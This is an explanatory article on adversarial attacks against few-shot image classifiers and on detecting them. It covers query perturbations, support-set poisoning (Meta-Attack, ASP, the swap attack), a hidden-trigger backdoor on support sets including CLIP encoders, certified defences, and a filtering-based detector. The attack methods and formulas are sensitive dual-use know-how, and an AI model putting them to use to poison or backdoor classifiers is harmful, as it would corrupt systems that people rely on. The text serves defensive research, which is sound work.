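# Detecting adversarial inputs to few-shot image classifiers

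## Few-shot classifiers, adversarial inputs and detection scores

A few-shot image classifier learns to recognise new classes of images from a handful of labelled examples, commonly between one and sixteen per class. Such classifiers are useful where labelled images are scarce, as with rare animals or newly released products. Like other neural networks, they can misclassify an image that someone has deliberately altered, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial input. One defence is to train the classifier to withstand such changes. Another is to add a detector, a separate test that scores each input and flags suspicious ones, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person.

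Most detectors were developed for ordinary classifiers, which learn a fixed list of classes from many labelled images. In few-shot classification, the classes change from task to task, and the classifier takes the labelled images as input, so an attacker may be able to tamper with them. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* that defences designed for conventional networks will fail on few-shot classifiers because there is too little data to fit the defences. How far that is true depends on how a classifier uses its few labelled images.

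### Episodes and prototypes

Suppose a wildlife survey needs to sort photographs of five animals: lynx, badger, fox, marten and wildcat. Someone labels five photographs of each. Those 25 pictures form the support set, and the unlabelled photographs to be sorted are the query images. Together they make up an episode. This one is a 5-way 5-shot task because it has five classes with five labelled images each.

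Researchers imitate this situation with fully labelled datasets. A common one is miniImageNet, which has 60,000 small colour images in 100 classes. The usual split has 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, so the test classes are new to the classifier. To build a test episode, the researcher picks five test classes at random, draws five images from each as the support set, draws more images from the same classes as queries, and hides the queries' labels from the classifier. Accuracy is the share of queries that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over several hundred episodes.

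The simplest widely used classifier for such tasks is the prototypical network, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. A neural network $f$ turns each image into an embedding, a vector of numbers. The prototype of class $k$ is the average embedding of its support images $S_k$:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

The model embeds a query image $x$ in the same way and chooses the class with the nearest prototype. It can also give probabilities, which fall off with the distance $d$ (usually the squared Euclidean distance):

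$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(x), c_k))}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d(f(x), c_j))}$$

Training also uses episodes, in which the network computes prototypes from the support images, classifies the queries, and adjusts its weights to make the true classes more probable. At test time the weights stay fixed, and learning a new class means computing one average. On 5-way miniImageNet tasks, Snell and colleagues reached 68.2% accuracy with five labelled images per class and 49.4% with one, where guessing would give 20%. Those figures are old and came from a small network with four convolutional blocks, but the rule is still used, including in several detectors.

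Two related designs, relation networks and cross-attention networks, recur in the literature on attacks. *Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proposed relation networks, which replace the fixed distance with a second trained network that takes the features of a query and a class together and outputs a similarity between 0 and 1. *Cross Attention Network for Few-shot Classification* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposed cross-attention networks, which compute a map of the corresponding image regions for every pair of class and query, and weight both sets of features by that map before comparing them. A query therefore has a different representation for each class the model compares it with, so anyone building a detector that measures a query's embedding has to choose one of these representations or use the features from before the attention step.

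### CLIP with no labelled images and with a few

Much current few-shot work starts from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and its training pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together while pushing mismatched pairs apart. The paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), showed that this is enough to classify images with no labelled examples at all, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a lynx." The text encoder turns each text into a vector $w_i$, the image encoder turns the picture into a vector $f$, and the model compares them by cosine similarity:

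$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, f)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(w_j, f)/\tau)}$$

CLIP learns the temperature $\tau$ in training, and its developers let it multiply the similarities by up to 100. At that setting, a gap of 0.03 between two cosines becomes odds of about 20 to 1. An attack can therefore turn one confident answer into another with a fairly small movement of the image's embedding.

The best CLIP model in the 2021 paper reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 classes. Across 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP on average matched a linear classifier fitted to its own image features with four labelled images per class. Zero-shot CLIP was much weaker on specialised material such as satellite photographs, where a few labelled images help most. Researchers have developed several methods for using these images, which differ in where they store the information from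 them.

Prompt tuning puts the trainable parameters in the text prompt. CoOp, introduced by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with a row of trainable vectors (16 by default). Training adjusts these vectors so that the model classifies the support images correctly, and leaves both encoders unchanged. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp improved accuracy over hand-written prompts by an average of about 15 percentage points across 11 datasets.

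Adapters work on the embedding instead. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, pass the image embedding $f$ through a small trainable network $A$ and blend the result with the original:

$$f^{*} = \alpha A(f) + (1-\alpha) f$$

The blending weight $\alpha$ keeps some of what CLIP already knew, which matters because a network trained on a handful of images easily overfits them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, do without training altogether. They store the embeddings $F$ of the support images alongside their labels $L$ and look them up when a query arrives:

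$$\text{logits} = \alpha \exp\!\big(-\beta(1 - fF^{\top})\big)L + fW^{\top}$$

Logits are raw class scores, before the conversion to probabilities. In the left-hand term, each stored image adds to the score of its own class, with a weight that grows with its similarity to the query. $\beta$ sets how sharply that weight falls as similarity decreases. The right-hand term is the ordinary zero-shot score, where $W$ holds the text embeddings. An attacker who alters the support images can corrupt the left-hand term but not the right-hand one, so CLIP's text knowledge somewhat limits the damage, while a prototypical network has no such second source of information.

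These lightweight methods became the norm because researchers believed that retraining all of CLIP on a few images would ruin it. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, attribute the damage to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's step by an estimate of its typical gradient size, and a tiny support set makes those estimates too low and the steps too big. In tests on six datasets, Adam averaged 14.5% accuracy. With its first step shrunk to the size that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would take, it reached 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for SGD.

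A companion paper, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, gives a recent comparison in the hardest setting, one labelled image per class, averaged over 11 datasets:

| Method | What the support images determine | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 64.1% |
| Tip-Adapter-F (Tip-Adapter with trained keys) | a store of image features | 64.2% |
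| CoOp | prompt vectors | 67.8% |
| LoRA | small low-rank additions to the weights | 70.5% |
| DynSignSparseSGD | fixed-size steps on a small share of the weights | 72.7% |

The last row is the team's own method, and all methods ran without tuning for each dataset, which probably hurts some more than others. Still, the ranking suggests that practice may move towards changing CLIP's own weights. That would be inconvenient for detectors whose thresholds were set on embeddings from the original CLIP. Prompt tuning of the text leaves the image encoder unchanged, so these thresholds can stay, but LoRA on the image encoder or full fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so the thresholds need to be set again.

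### Perturbations and the attacks that find them

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an image $x$, chosen to make a model err. The standard way to define "small" is a norm budget, which allows the attacker any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\varepsilon$ caps the change to each colour value. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each value may move by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, but all of them may move at once. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\varepsilon$ caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. For example, a miniImageNet picture of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 colour values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 4.6, on a scale where colour values run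 from 0 to 1.

CLIP is also vulnerable to such attacks. *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the norm-budget definition for attacks on CLIP and describes the model as highly sensitive to small, often imperceptible changes to the image, even when the class texts are unchanged.

The attacks below are white-box attacks: the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, which tell how the model's error changes with each colour value. The oldest of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and takes a single step:

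$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model with weights $\theta$ is about the true label $y$. For each colour value, the attacker checks whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves it by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. A linear score $w \cdot x$ is the simplest example of why this works so well. A step of $\varepsilon$ in the sign of each weight changes the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The sum has one term for each colour value in the image, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large one. The 2014 paper took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks behave in a largely linear way. One of the networks it tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

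FGSM trades strength for speed. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, its purpose was never to find the smallest perturbation that works. Real networks curve, so a direction that looks best at the starting point may be poor further along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

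The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly takes a step of size $\alpha$ and applies the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$, which brings any colour value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within that limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, and few-shot researchers use it for the same purpose.

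Carlini and Wagner's attack turns the problem round. Instead of doing the most harm within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. In the notation of Tan and colleagues, where $h(x)_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 + \text{const} \cdot \max\Big(-\kappa,\; \max_{i \ne t} h(x+\delta)_i - h(x+\delta)_t\Big)$$

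The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second decreases as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops decreasing once the target leads by the margin $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, moving the image further past the decision boundary doesn't reduce the second term, so the adversarial image tends to lie just beyond the boundary. PGD keeps increasing the loss until its steps run out, so it tends to push an image deep into a wrong class. A detector that looks for embeddings far from their usual location could therefore do well against PGD and poorly against Carlini-Wagner, so a result on one attack is weak evidence of performance against the other.

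AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks with preset settings and counts the model as fooled if any of them succeeds. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth only queries the model's outputs.

In their basic form, these attacks do not account for a detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its score to the loss and try to fool the classifier and the detector at once, which is called an adaptive attack.

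### Where the attacker strikes

An attacker can perturb the query image or the support set in a few-shot task, and the two attacks need different detectors.

In the familiar attack on a query image, the support set is clean, so the prototypes are unaffected, and the attacker alters the image that the model is about to label. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) test few-shot classifiers this way in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, using PGD on the query images under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. For a prototypical network with squared Euclidean distance, the border between two classes is a flat surface halfway between their prototypes. If a query's embedding lies at distance $a$ from its own prototype and $b$ from a rival, and the two prototypes are $L$ apart, its distance to the border is $(b^2 - a^2)/(2L)$. For example, if a photograph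 of a lynx lies at distance 3 from the lynx prototype and 5 from the wildcat prototype, and the prototypes are 4 apart, shifting its embedding by just over 2 in the right direction makes the model label it a wildcat.

In support poisoning, the attacker alters the labelled support images so that the model misclassifies later, unaltered queries. In the version Tan and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a target class and perturbs all of its support images. Each optimisation step uses a new random choice of other classes and query images, so that the attack works regardless of which ones the model is later given. The attacker then replaces the defender's originals with the perturbed images, which still look like the target class to a person.

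In the lynx example's prototypical network, the attacker has to do this by moving the lynx prototype until it is more than 5 from the query, which stays fixed. Pushing the prototype directly away from the query by just over 2 is enough. Because the prototype is an average of five embeddings, the attacker can shift all five by that amount in the same direction, or a single one by just over 10. In a 1-shot task, the prototype is the embedding of the one labelled image, so shifting that embedding moves the prototype by the same amount.

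A query detector examines one unlabelled image at a time. It can compare the image with the prototypes, with other clean images, or with the model's response to a slightly changed copy, and it has to run on every query. A support-set detector examines a small group of images that share a label and judges whether they behave as a clean group would. It can run once, before any query arrives, and it can compare the images with one another, except in a 1-shot task, where each class has only one. Missing a poisoned support set does more harm than missing an adversarial query, because the set affects every later query of that class. A query detector cannot simply be applied to support sets. If it uses the support set as its clean reference, poisoning corrupts that reference, and a clean photograph of a lynx may look out of place.

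Zero-shot CLIP has no support set, so the query is the only image an attacker can target. Adapting CLIP with a few labelled images adds a support set, which the attacker can also target.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector usually outputs a single number, the detection score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious inputs. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

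Research papers most commonly summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With the threshold at 0.5, this detector catches two of the three adversarial images and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones.

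AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. A detector that scores 90% of adversarial inputs above every clean input, and the remaining 10% below every clean input, has an AUROC of 0.9 and can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. A detector that scores every adversarial input above 90% of clean inputs and below the other 10% also has an AUROC of 0.9. But if an operator tolerates false alarms on only 5% of clean inputs, the threshold must be above all the adversarial scores, and the second detector catches nothing. Many papers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 5% or 1%. Others fix the true positive rate and report the false positive rate.

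Setting a detection threshold for a chosen false positive rate requires many clean images, and few-shot tasks have hardly any. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images, so a 5% false positive rate corresponds to 1.25 images. The threshold therefore has to come from other classes with plenty of data, on the assumption that clean images of the new classes will score in the same range. That assumption can fail, most obviously when the new classes look unlike the old ones. A paper can avoid the problem by setting its threshold on the test classes, but a user with only the support set could not.

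What a given false positive rate costs in practice depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives 100,000 query images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 adversarial images. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean ones, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Of 5,090 alarms in all, 95 are right, or under 2%. The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are adversarial, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, is

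$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Only the mix of inputs has changed, and neither the AUROC nor the two rates depends on that mix. For half of the service's alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a level at which few papers report results.

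A given false positive rate is easier to tolerate for support sets, because there are far fewer of them to check. An operator who tests one new class a week at a 5% false positive rate would face two or three false alarms a year, and each would mean looking again at five photographs.

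## Attacks that alter the labelled examples

An attack on a query image spoils one prediction, while a poisoned support set can spoil every later one for a class. The two attacks also pose different optimisation problems. Let $x$ be the support images, $y$ their labels, and $g(x, y)$ whatever the classifier computes from them, such as prototypes or adjusted weights. Let $f$ be the rule that uses the result to label a query $x^*$, whose true label is $y^*$. Someone attacking the query looks for

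$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^*+\delta,\; g(x, y)),\; y^*\big)$$

and someone attacking the support set looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^*,\; g(x+\delta, y)),\; y^*\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and a norm budget limits $\delta$ in both cases. In the second problem the perturbation acts through $g$, so the attacker needs gradients of the learning procedure as well as of the finished classifier. There is a further difficulty. The queries usually arrive after the attack, so the attacker has to optimise on other images in their place and hope that the damage carries over.

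Getting altered images into a support set may be easier than it sounds. People use few-shot learning because they have few labelled images, and Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* that this shortage also leads them to accept images from sources they do not fully trust.

### Meta-Attack

*Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents Meta-Attack, designed for an attacker who can see the support set but no queries. The attacker uses the clean support images in place of queries. At each step, the classifier learns from the current altered set, and the attacker changes the altered images to increase the classifier's loss on the clean ones. A classifier that can't recognise the clean support images will probably also fail on new images of the same classes. The attacker may alter only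 a few images and chooses them by greedy search, adding whichever image does the most harm at each step.

The main target was MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a few-shot method that learns a set of starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent on the support set produce a working classifier. Xu and colleagues ran 5-way 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet with a budget of 8/255 per colour value. MAML's accuracy fell as follows:

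| Support images altered, of 25 | MAML with 1 learning step | MAML with 10 learning steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. Adding random noise within the same budget to ten images lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the damage comes from the choice of perturbation, not its size. The starting accuracies are slightly inflated because the test left out tasks on which the unattacked classifier did poorly. MAML was more robust on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. Even with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, altering one image lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 96.2%, and altering ten lowered it to 61.4%.

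Xu and colleagues also attacked single classes, and cut MAML's accuracy on a class to around 10% by altering all five of its support images. Altering only the images of a different class also lowered accuracy on the target class somewhat, most of all when MAML took a single learning step. This indirect attack had little effect on prototypical networks, which they tested on Omniglot, probably because each prototype is computed only from its own class's support images. Altering another class's images can therefore harm the target class's queries only by moving the other class's prototype closer to them. In MAML, every support image changes weights that all the classes share.

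### Joint optimisation and the swap attack

In adversarial support poisoning (ASP), an attacker who has extra labelled images of the same classes uses them in place of the future queries. The attack optimises all the poisoned images together, passing gradients back through the classifier's adaptation to the task, so that the images reinforce one another. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021) introduced ASP in *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, reported that it could push accuracy below chance, and proposed adversarial training as a remedy.

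Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) give the fullest figures in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*. They mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, which compares queries with prototypes but also adapts its feature extractor to each task. A second network uses the support set to compute numbers that scale and shift the extractor's internal features. Altered support images can therefore both move the prototypes and distort how the model represents clean queries. They report similar results for MAML, prototypical networks and CNAPs, the predecessor of Simple CNAPs.

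The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets. The number of classes and labelled (support) images varies from task to task, with up to 500 support images per task. The attacker altered 20% of the images in each class, by up to 5% of the colour range (about 13 of 255 steps). The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, separately for the queries the attacker optimised on and for new ones.

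| Dataset | No attack | ASP, attacker's own queries | ASP, new queries | Swap attack, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Quick Draw | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| Traffic signs | 35.2% | 4.1% | 12.3% | 24.8% |
| MS COCO | 44.1% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 29.2% |
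| MNIST | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 1.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |

ASP reduced accuracy on new queries from 65% to 21%, averaged over the ten datasets. It was least effective on the two datasets of simple drawings, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Quick Draw (sketches), much as Meta-Attack was least effective on Omniglot.

The last column shows a baseline from Oldewage and colleagues, the swap attack, which needs less computation because it does not pass gradients through the learning procedure. The attacker lets the classifier learn from a clean support set, makes ordinary adversarial queries against it, and then puts those images into the support set under their true labels. This does some harm because if a perturbed photograph of a fox has the embedding of a badger, labelling it "fox" moves the fox prototype towards the badgers.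 But the images are not optimised to move the prototype, and the swap attack left average accuracy at 51%.

All of these figures are for an attacker who has the victim's exact model. Oldewage and colleagues also built poisoned images on one model and used them against another. The second model was similar to the first. It was still Simple CNAPs, with a feature extractor trained on the same data under similar conditions, but without the adaptive scaling. On CIFAR-100, with half of the support set altered by up to 30% of the colour range, ASP cut the original model's accuracy from 54.5% to 3.6%, and the swap attack cut it to 6.6%. On the other model, accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.9% with ASP and 29.9% with the swap attack, so joint optimisation gave almost no advantage there. The paper describes image changes of this size as mostly imperceptible, which seems generous because they are nearly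 ten times the usual 8/255.

The ImageNet results were stranger, because the swap attack reduced accuracy more on the other extractor, which the attacker had never used, than on the original model. With changes of up to 10% of the colour range, the swap attack reduced accuracy from 54.1% to 50.9% on the original model and from 45.7% to 35.7% on the other extractor. ASP reduced it to 16.0% on the original model and 41.8% on the other extractor.

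Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for ASP's poor transfer. The images might be overfitted to the original model and its support set, or the two models might draw their class boundaries in different places. They tried a remedy for each, and variants:

- Relabelling the attacker's support set with the victim's own predictions, to bring the boundaries into line, helped both attacks about equally. ASP left the victim at 19.2% and the swap attack at 21.4%.
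- Starting ASP from the images of an ordinary query attack brought no improvement.
- Exchanging the clean support images during optimisation, so that the poisoned ones would depend less on their company, brought none either.
- Randomly switching off parts of the adaptive scaling gave ASP at best a small lead (26.5% against 30.5%), which the team judged statistically insignificant.

They conclude that ASP is impractical because it transfers poorly and attackers rarely have access to the victim's model. Poor transfer protects classifiers built on CLIP less, because CLIP's weights are public and many few-shot methods leave the image encoder unchanged. An attacker who guesses the right version of CLIP already has most of the victim's model. Tests of support-set detectors should probably also include the swap attack, which takes little computation and works about as well as ASP when the attacker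 has to guess the victim's model.

### One class across many tasks

ASP and Meta-Attack each poison one particular task. Tan and colleagues devised an attack that targets one class, such as lynx, and resamples the other classes and the queries at every step so that the attack works in any task containing that class. They built it to test a detector that compares support images with one another.

Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Feature Preserving Autoencoders*, measured how well the damage carried over to new tasks. They attacked a relation network and a cross-attention network in 5-way 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They altered all five support images of the target class, using either PGD with a budget of 12/255 or a variant of Carlini-Wagner, and made 50 sets of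 perturbations for each of ten classes. One test kept the altered support images and drew new queries and new companion classes. A harder test took the stored perturbations and added them to newly drawn support images of the target class. The success rate is the share of target-class queries that the classifier then got wrong:

| Classifier and dataset | Errors with no attack | Same altered images: PGD / Carlini-Wagner | New support images: PGD / Carlini-Wagner |
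|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network, miniImageNet | 27.3% | 100% / 99.3% | 41.6% / 30.3% |
| Relation network, CUB | 15.8% | 100% / 97.9% | 25.5% / 19.4% |
| Cross-attention network, miniImageNet | 21.3% | 99.9% / 97.5% | 72.6% / 28.5% |
| Cross-attention network, CUB | 11.0% | 100% / 97.2% | 58.5% / 36.9% |

With the same altered images, the classifier almost never recognised the class again. The success rates for new images overstate the attack's effect because they count every misclassified query, including those that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. The column of errors with no attack, calculated from the accuracies that Tan and colleagues report for ordinary tasks, gives a rough idea of how many there are. On new images, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations added only three or four percentage points to the relation network's normal error rate. PGD had a larger effect on the cross-attention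 network, which misclassified more than half of the queries. Success on new images also varied widely from class to class.

For a user, the same-images test is the relevant one if an attacker slips finished pictures into a folder of examples. The other test is relevant if the attacker doesn't choose the photographs but can add a fixed pattern to them, for instance by tampering with the software that collects them.

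The extended study of 2021 added prototypical networks and weaker perturbations. Even at 3/255, the attacks succeeded about as well as before with the same altered images, but success on new ones dropped further. Altering one support image of five instead of all five weakened the attack on the cross-attention network, with both the same images and new ones. Tan and colleagues found that this change weakened the attack more than it weakened their detector. One image moves a class average much less than five do, and the limit on pixel changes keeps it from making up the difference. Altering a single image can still be effective against other classifiers. Xu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of MAML with one learning step by 15 points across the whole task by altering one well-chosen image of 25.

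### Backdoored support sets

A user could notice any of the attacks described so far by testing the classifier on a few clean photographs. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the classifier works normally until a query contains a particular pattern, the trigger. It then gives the label the attacker chose.

Liu and colleagues first tried established backdoor attacks on few-shot classifiers, and these mostly failed. With so few images, the model learned either the real classes or the trigger, but seldom both. The tampering was also easy to notice. Many older attacks put the trigger on images with wrong labels, which can be hard to spot among thousands of training images, but one mislabelled image per class in a 5-shot task is a fifth of the support set. Attacks that keep the labels correct tend to leave a visible patch on the support images.

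Their own attack separates the trigger from the support set. It optimises a small patch so that any image carrying it has an embedding far from those of clean images. It then makes changes of at most 8/255 to the support images, which move the embeddings of the target class towards those of patched images and the embeddings of the other classes away from them. All labels stay correct, and the patch itself appears only later, on the query. In 5-way 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet, the patch covered 16 by 16 pixels of an 84-by-84 picture, or under 4% of its area. The results for three types of classifier were:

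| Classifier | Patched queries given the attacker's label | Accuracy on clean queries | The same without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ (fits a final layer to the support images) | 89.1% | 65.5% | 71.4% |
| MAML | 81.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| Prototypical network | 60.1% | 61.6% | 69.9% |

Accuracy on clean queries fell by two to eight points, which a user with a handful of test photographs would be unlikely to notice. Prototypical networks resisted the attack best, probably because they do no training on the support set. The attack also succeeded on 77.1% of patched queries against Baseline++ with one image per class. With CLIP's image encoders as feature extractors, success ranged from 81.8% to 99.9%, and accuracy on clean queries stayed between 87% and 96%. Liu and colleagues attribute these results to CLIP's better features, which separate the patched images more cleanly from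 the rest, and if they are right, better encoders make this attack easier.

Further training on the clean originals of its support images did not remove the infected classifier's backdoor. The trigger still worked more than 80% of the time, so a user who finds tampered images should discard the fitted classifier as well as the images. Neural Cleanse, a tool that checks trained models for backdoors, did not flag the classifier, giving it an anomaly score of 0.67 when only scores above 2 count as suspicious.

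The attack has two weak points. First, it needs the victim's feature extractor. Poisoned sets made with a different extractor succeeded only about 20% of the time, which is chance in a task with five classes, and combining several extractors raised this to just over 40%. Second, the attacker has to place a visible patch on the query. Smaller patches work less well, and at 6 by 6 pixels, success on Baseline++ fell to 36.6%. The patch also gives a detector a second opportunity to catch the attack by examining queries, which it doesn't have when the later queries are clean.

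### How many altered images a classifier can tolerate

Attack results show how much damage a particular method did, and a better method might do more. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a CLIP-based classifier, LeFCert, that can prove for a given query that changing a certain number of support images would not alter its answer, however large the changes.

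LeFCert measures the distance from the query to each support image of a class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and adds up the rest. It combines this sum with the query's distance to the class text, weighted by a similarly trimmed average of the distances between the support images and that text. With ten images per class, it can discard four distances at each end and keep the middle two. An attacker who alters four images can change which distances are kept, but the kept values stay within the range of the clean images' distances. An attacker who alters five can push one of the two kept distances outside that range.

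The results match this arithmetic. In 5-way 10-shot tasks on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, LeFCert classified 98% of queries correctly with a clean support set. It was both correct and provably safe against three altered images for 96% of queries, but against five for none. That test had only 50 queries. In a larger test with 500, LeFCert was correct and provably safe for 90% of queries against four altered images and again for none against five. Without the text term, LeFCert reduces to an earlier method, FCert, which reached 37% against four. This supports the expectation that CLIP's knowledge of the class names limits what an attacker can achieve through the images.

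Lai and colleagues can certify predictions when more than half of a class's labelled images are altered only by assuming that each change is tiny. One variant of their method, which adds noise to the images and removes it with a generative model, certified 48% of queries on tieredImageNet against seven altered images, each with an $\ell_2$ change of at most 0.1. By comparison, if colour values run from 0 to 1, moving every value in a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ change of about 12. The variant also took about an hour for ten episodes, compared with five seconds for plain LeFCert.

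With five images per class, the same trimming rule can discard two distances at each end, so it protects against two altered images in a class. With one image per class, it protects against none. Plain LeFCert's guarantee therefore covers neither the main form of Tan and colleagues' attack, which alters every image of the target class, nor Liu and colleagues' backdoor, which alters the entire support set.

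## Comparing labelled examples with each other after filtering

The trimming rules of LeFCert and its predecessor, *FCert* (2024), do not protect the classifier if an attacker alters all five labelled photographs of a lynx. Tan and colleagues designed a detector that works in this case. It uses the suspect images, the classifier and a filter, which can be any function that turns an image into a similar one, such as a slight blur.

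Tan, Chong and colleagues introduced the method in a 2020 paper. In a peer-reviewed workshop version, *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-Shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2021), they say that it is, to the best of their knowledge, the first detector for adversarial support sets. Their extended study, also from 2021, added two more filters and two baselines, and most of the figures below come from it.

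### The score

The detector takes the support images of one class and holds one out at random. The classifier learns the class from the remaining images and computes logits for the held-out one. Next, the filter processes the remaining images, the classifier learns the class again from the filtered versions, and it computes new logits for the same held-out image, which stays unfiltered. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the logits:

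$$U_{adv} = \big\| h(r(S_{aux}), Q_{aux}) - h(S_{aux}, Q_{aux}) \big\|_1$$

Here $Q_{aux}$ is the held-out image, $S_{aux}$ the remaining images, $r$ the filter, and $h(S, Q)$ the logits for image $Q$ after the classifier has learned from $S$. The classifier still uses the task's other classes as usual, although the formula omits them. If $U_{adv}$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the whole set.

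The following logits are invented. They are for the lynx task and a prototypical network, whose logits are negative squared distances.

| Held-out photograph | Lynx logit before filtering | Lynx logit after filtering | Logit of the nearest rival, fox | $U_{adv}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a clean set | −20 | −22 | −31 | 2 |
| From an altered set | −12 | −27 | −30 | 15 |

A threshold of 5 would flag the second set. Only the lynx logit changes, because the filter processes only lynx photographs and a prototypical network computes the other logits from other classes' images. As the formula is written, the same holds for relation networks and cross-attention networks, which compare a query with one class at a time. In MAML, all support images affect shared weights, so all five logits would change.

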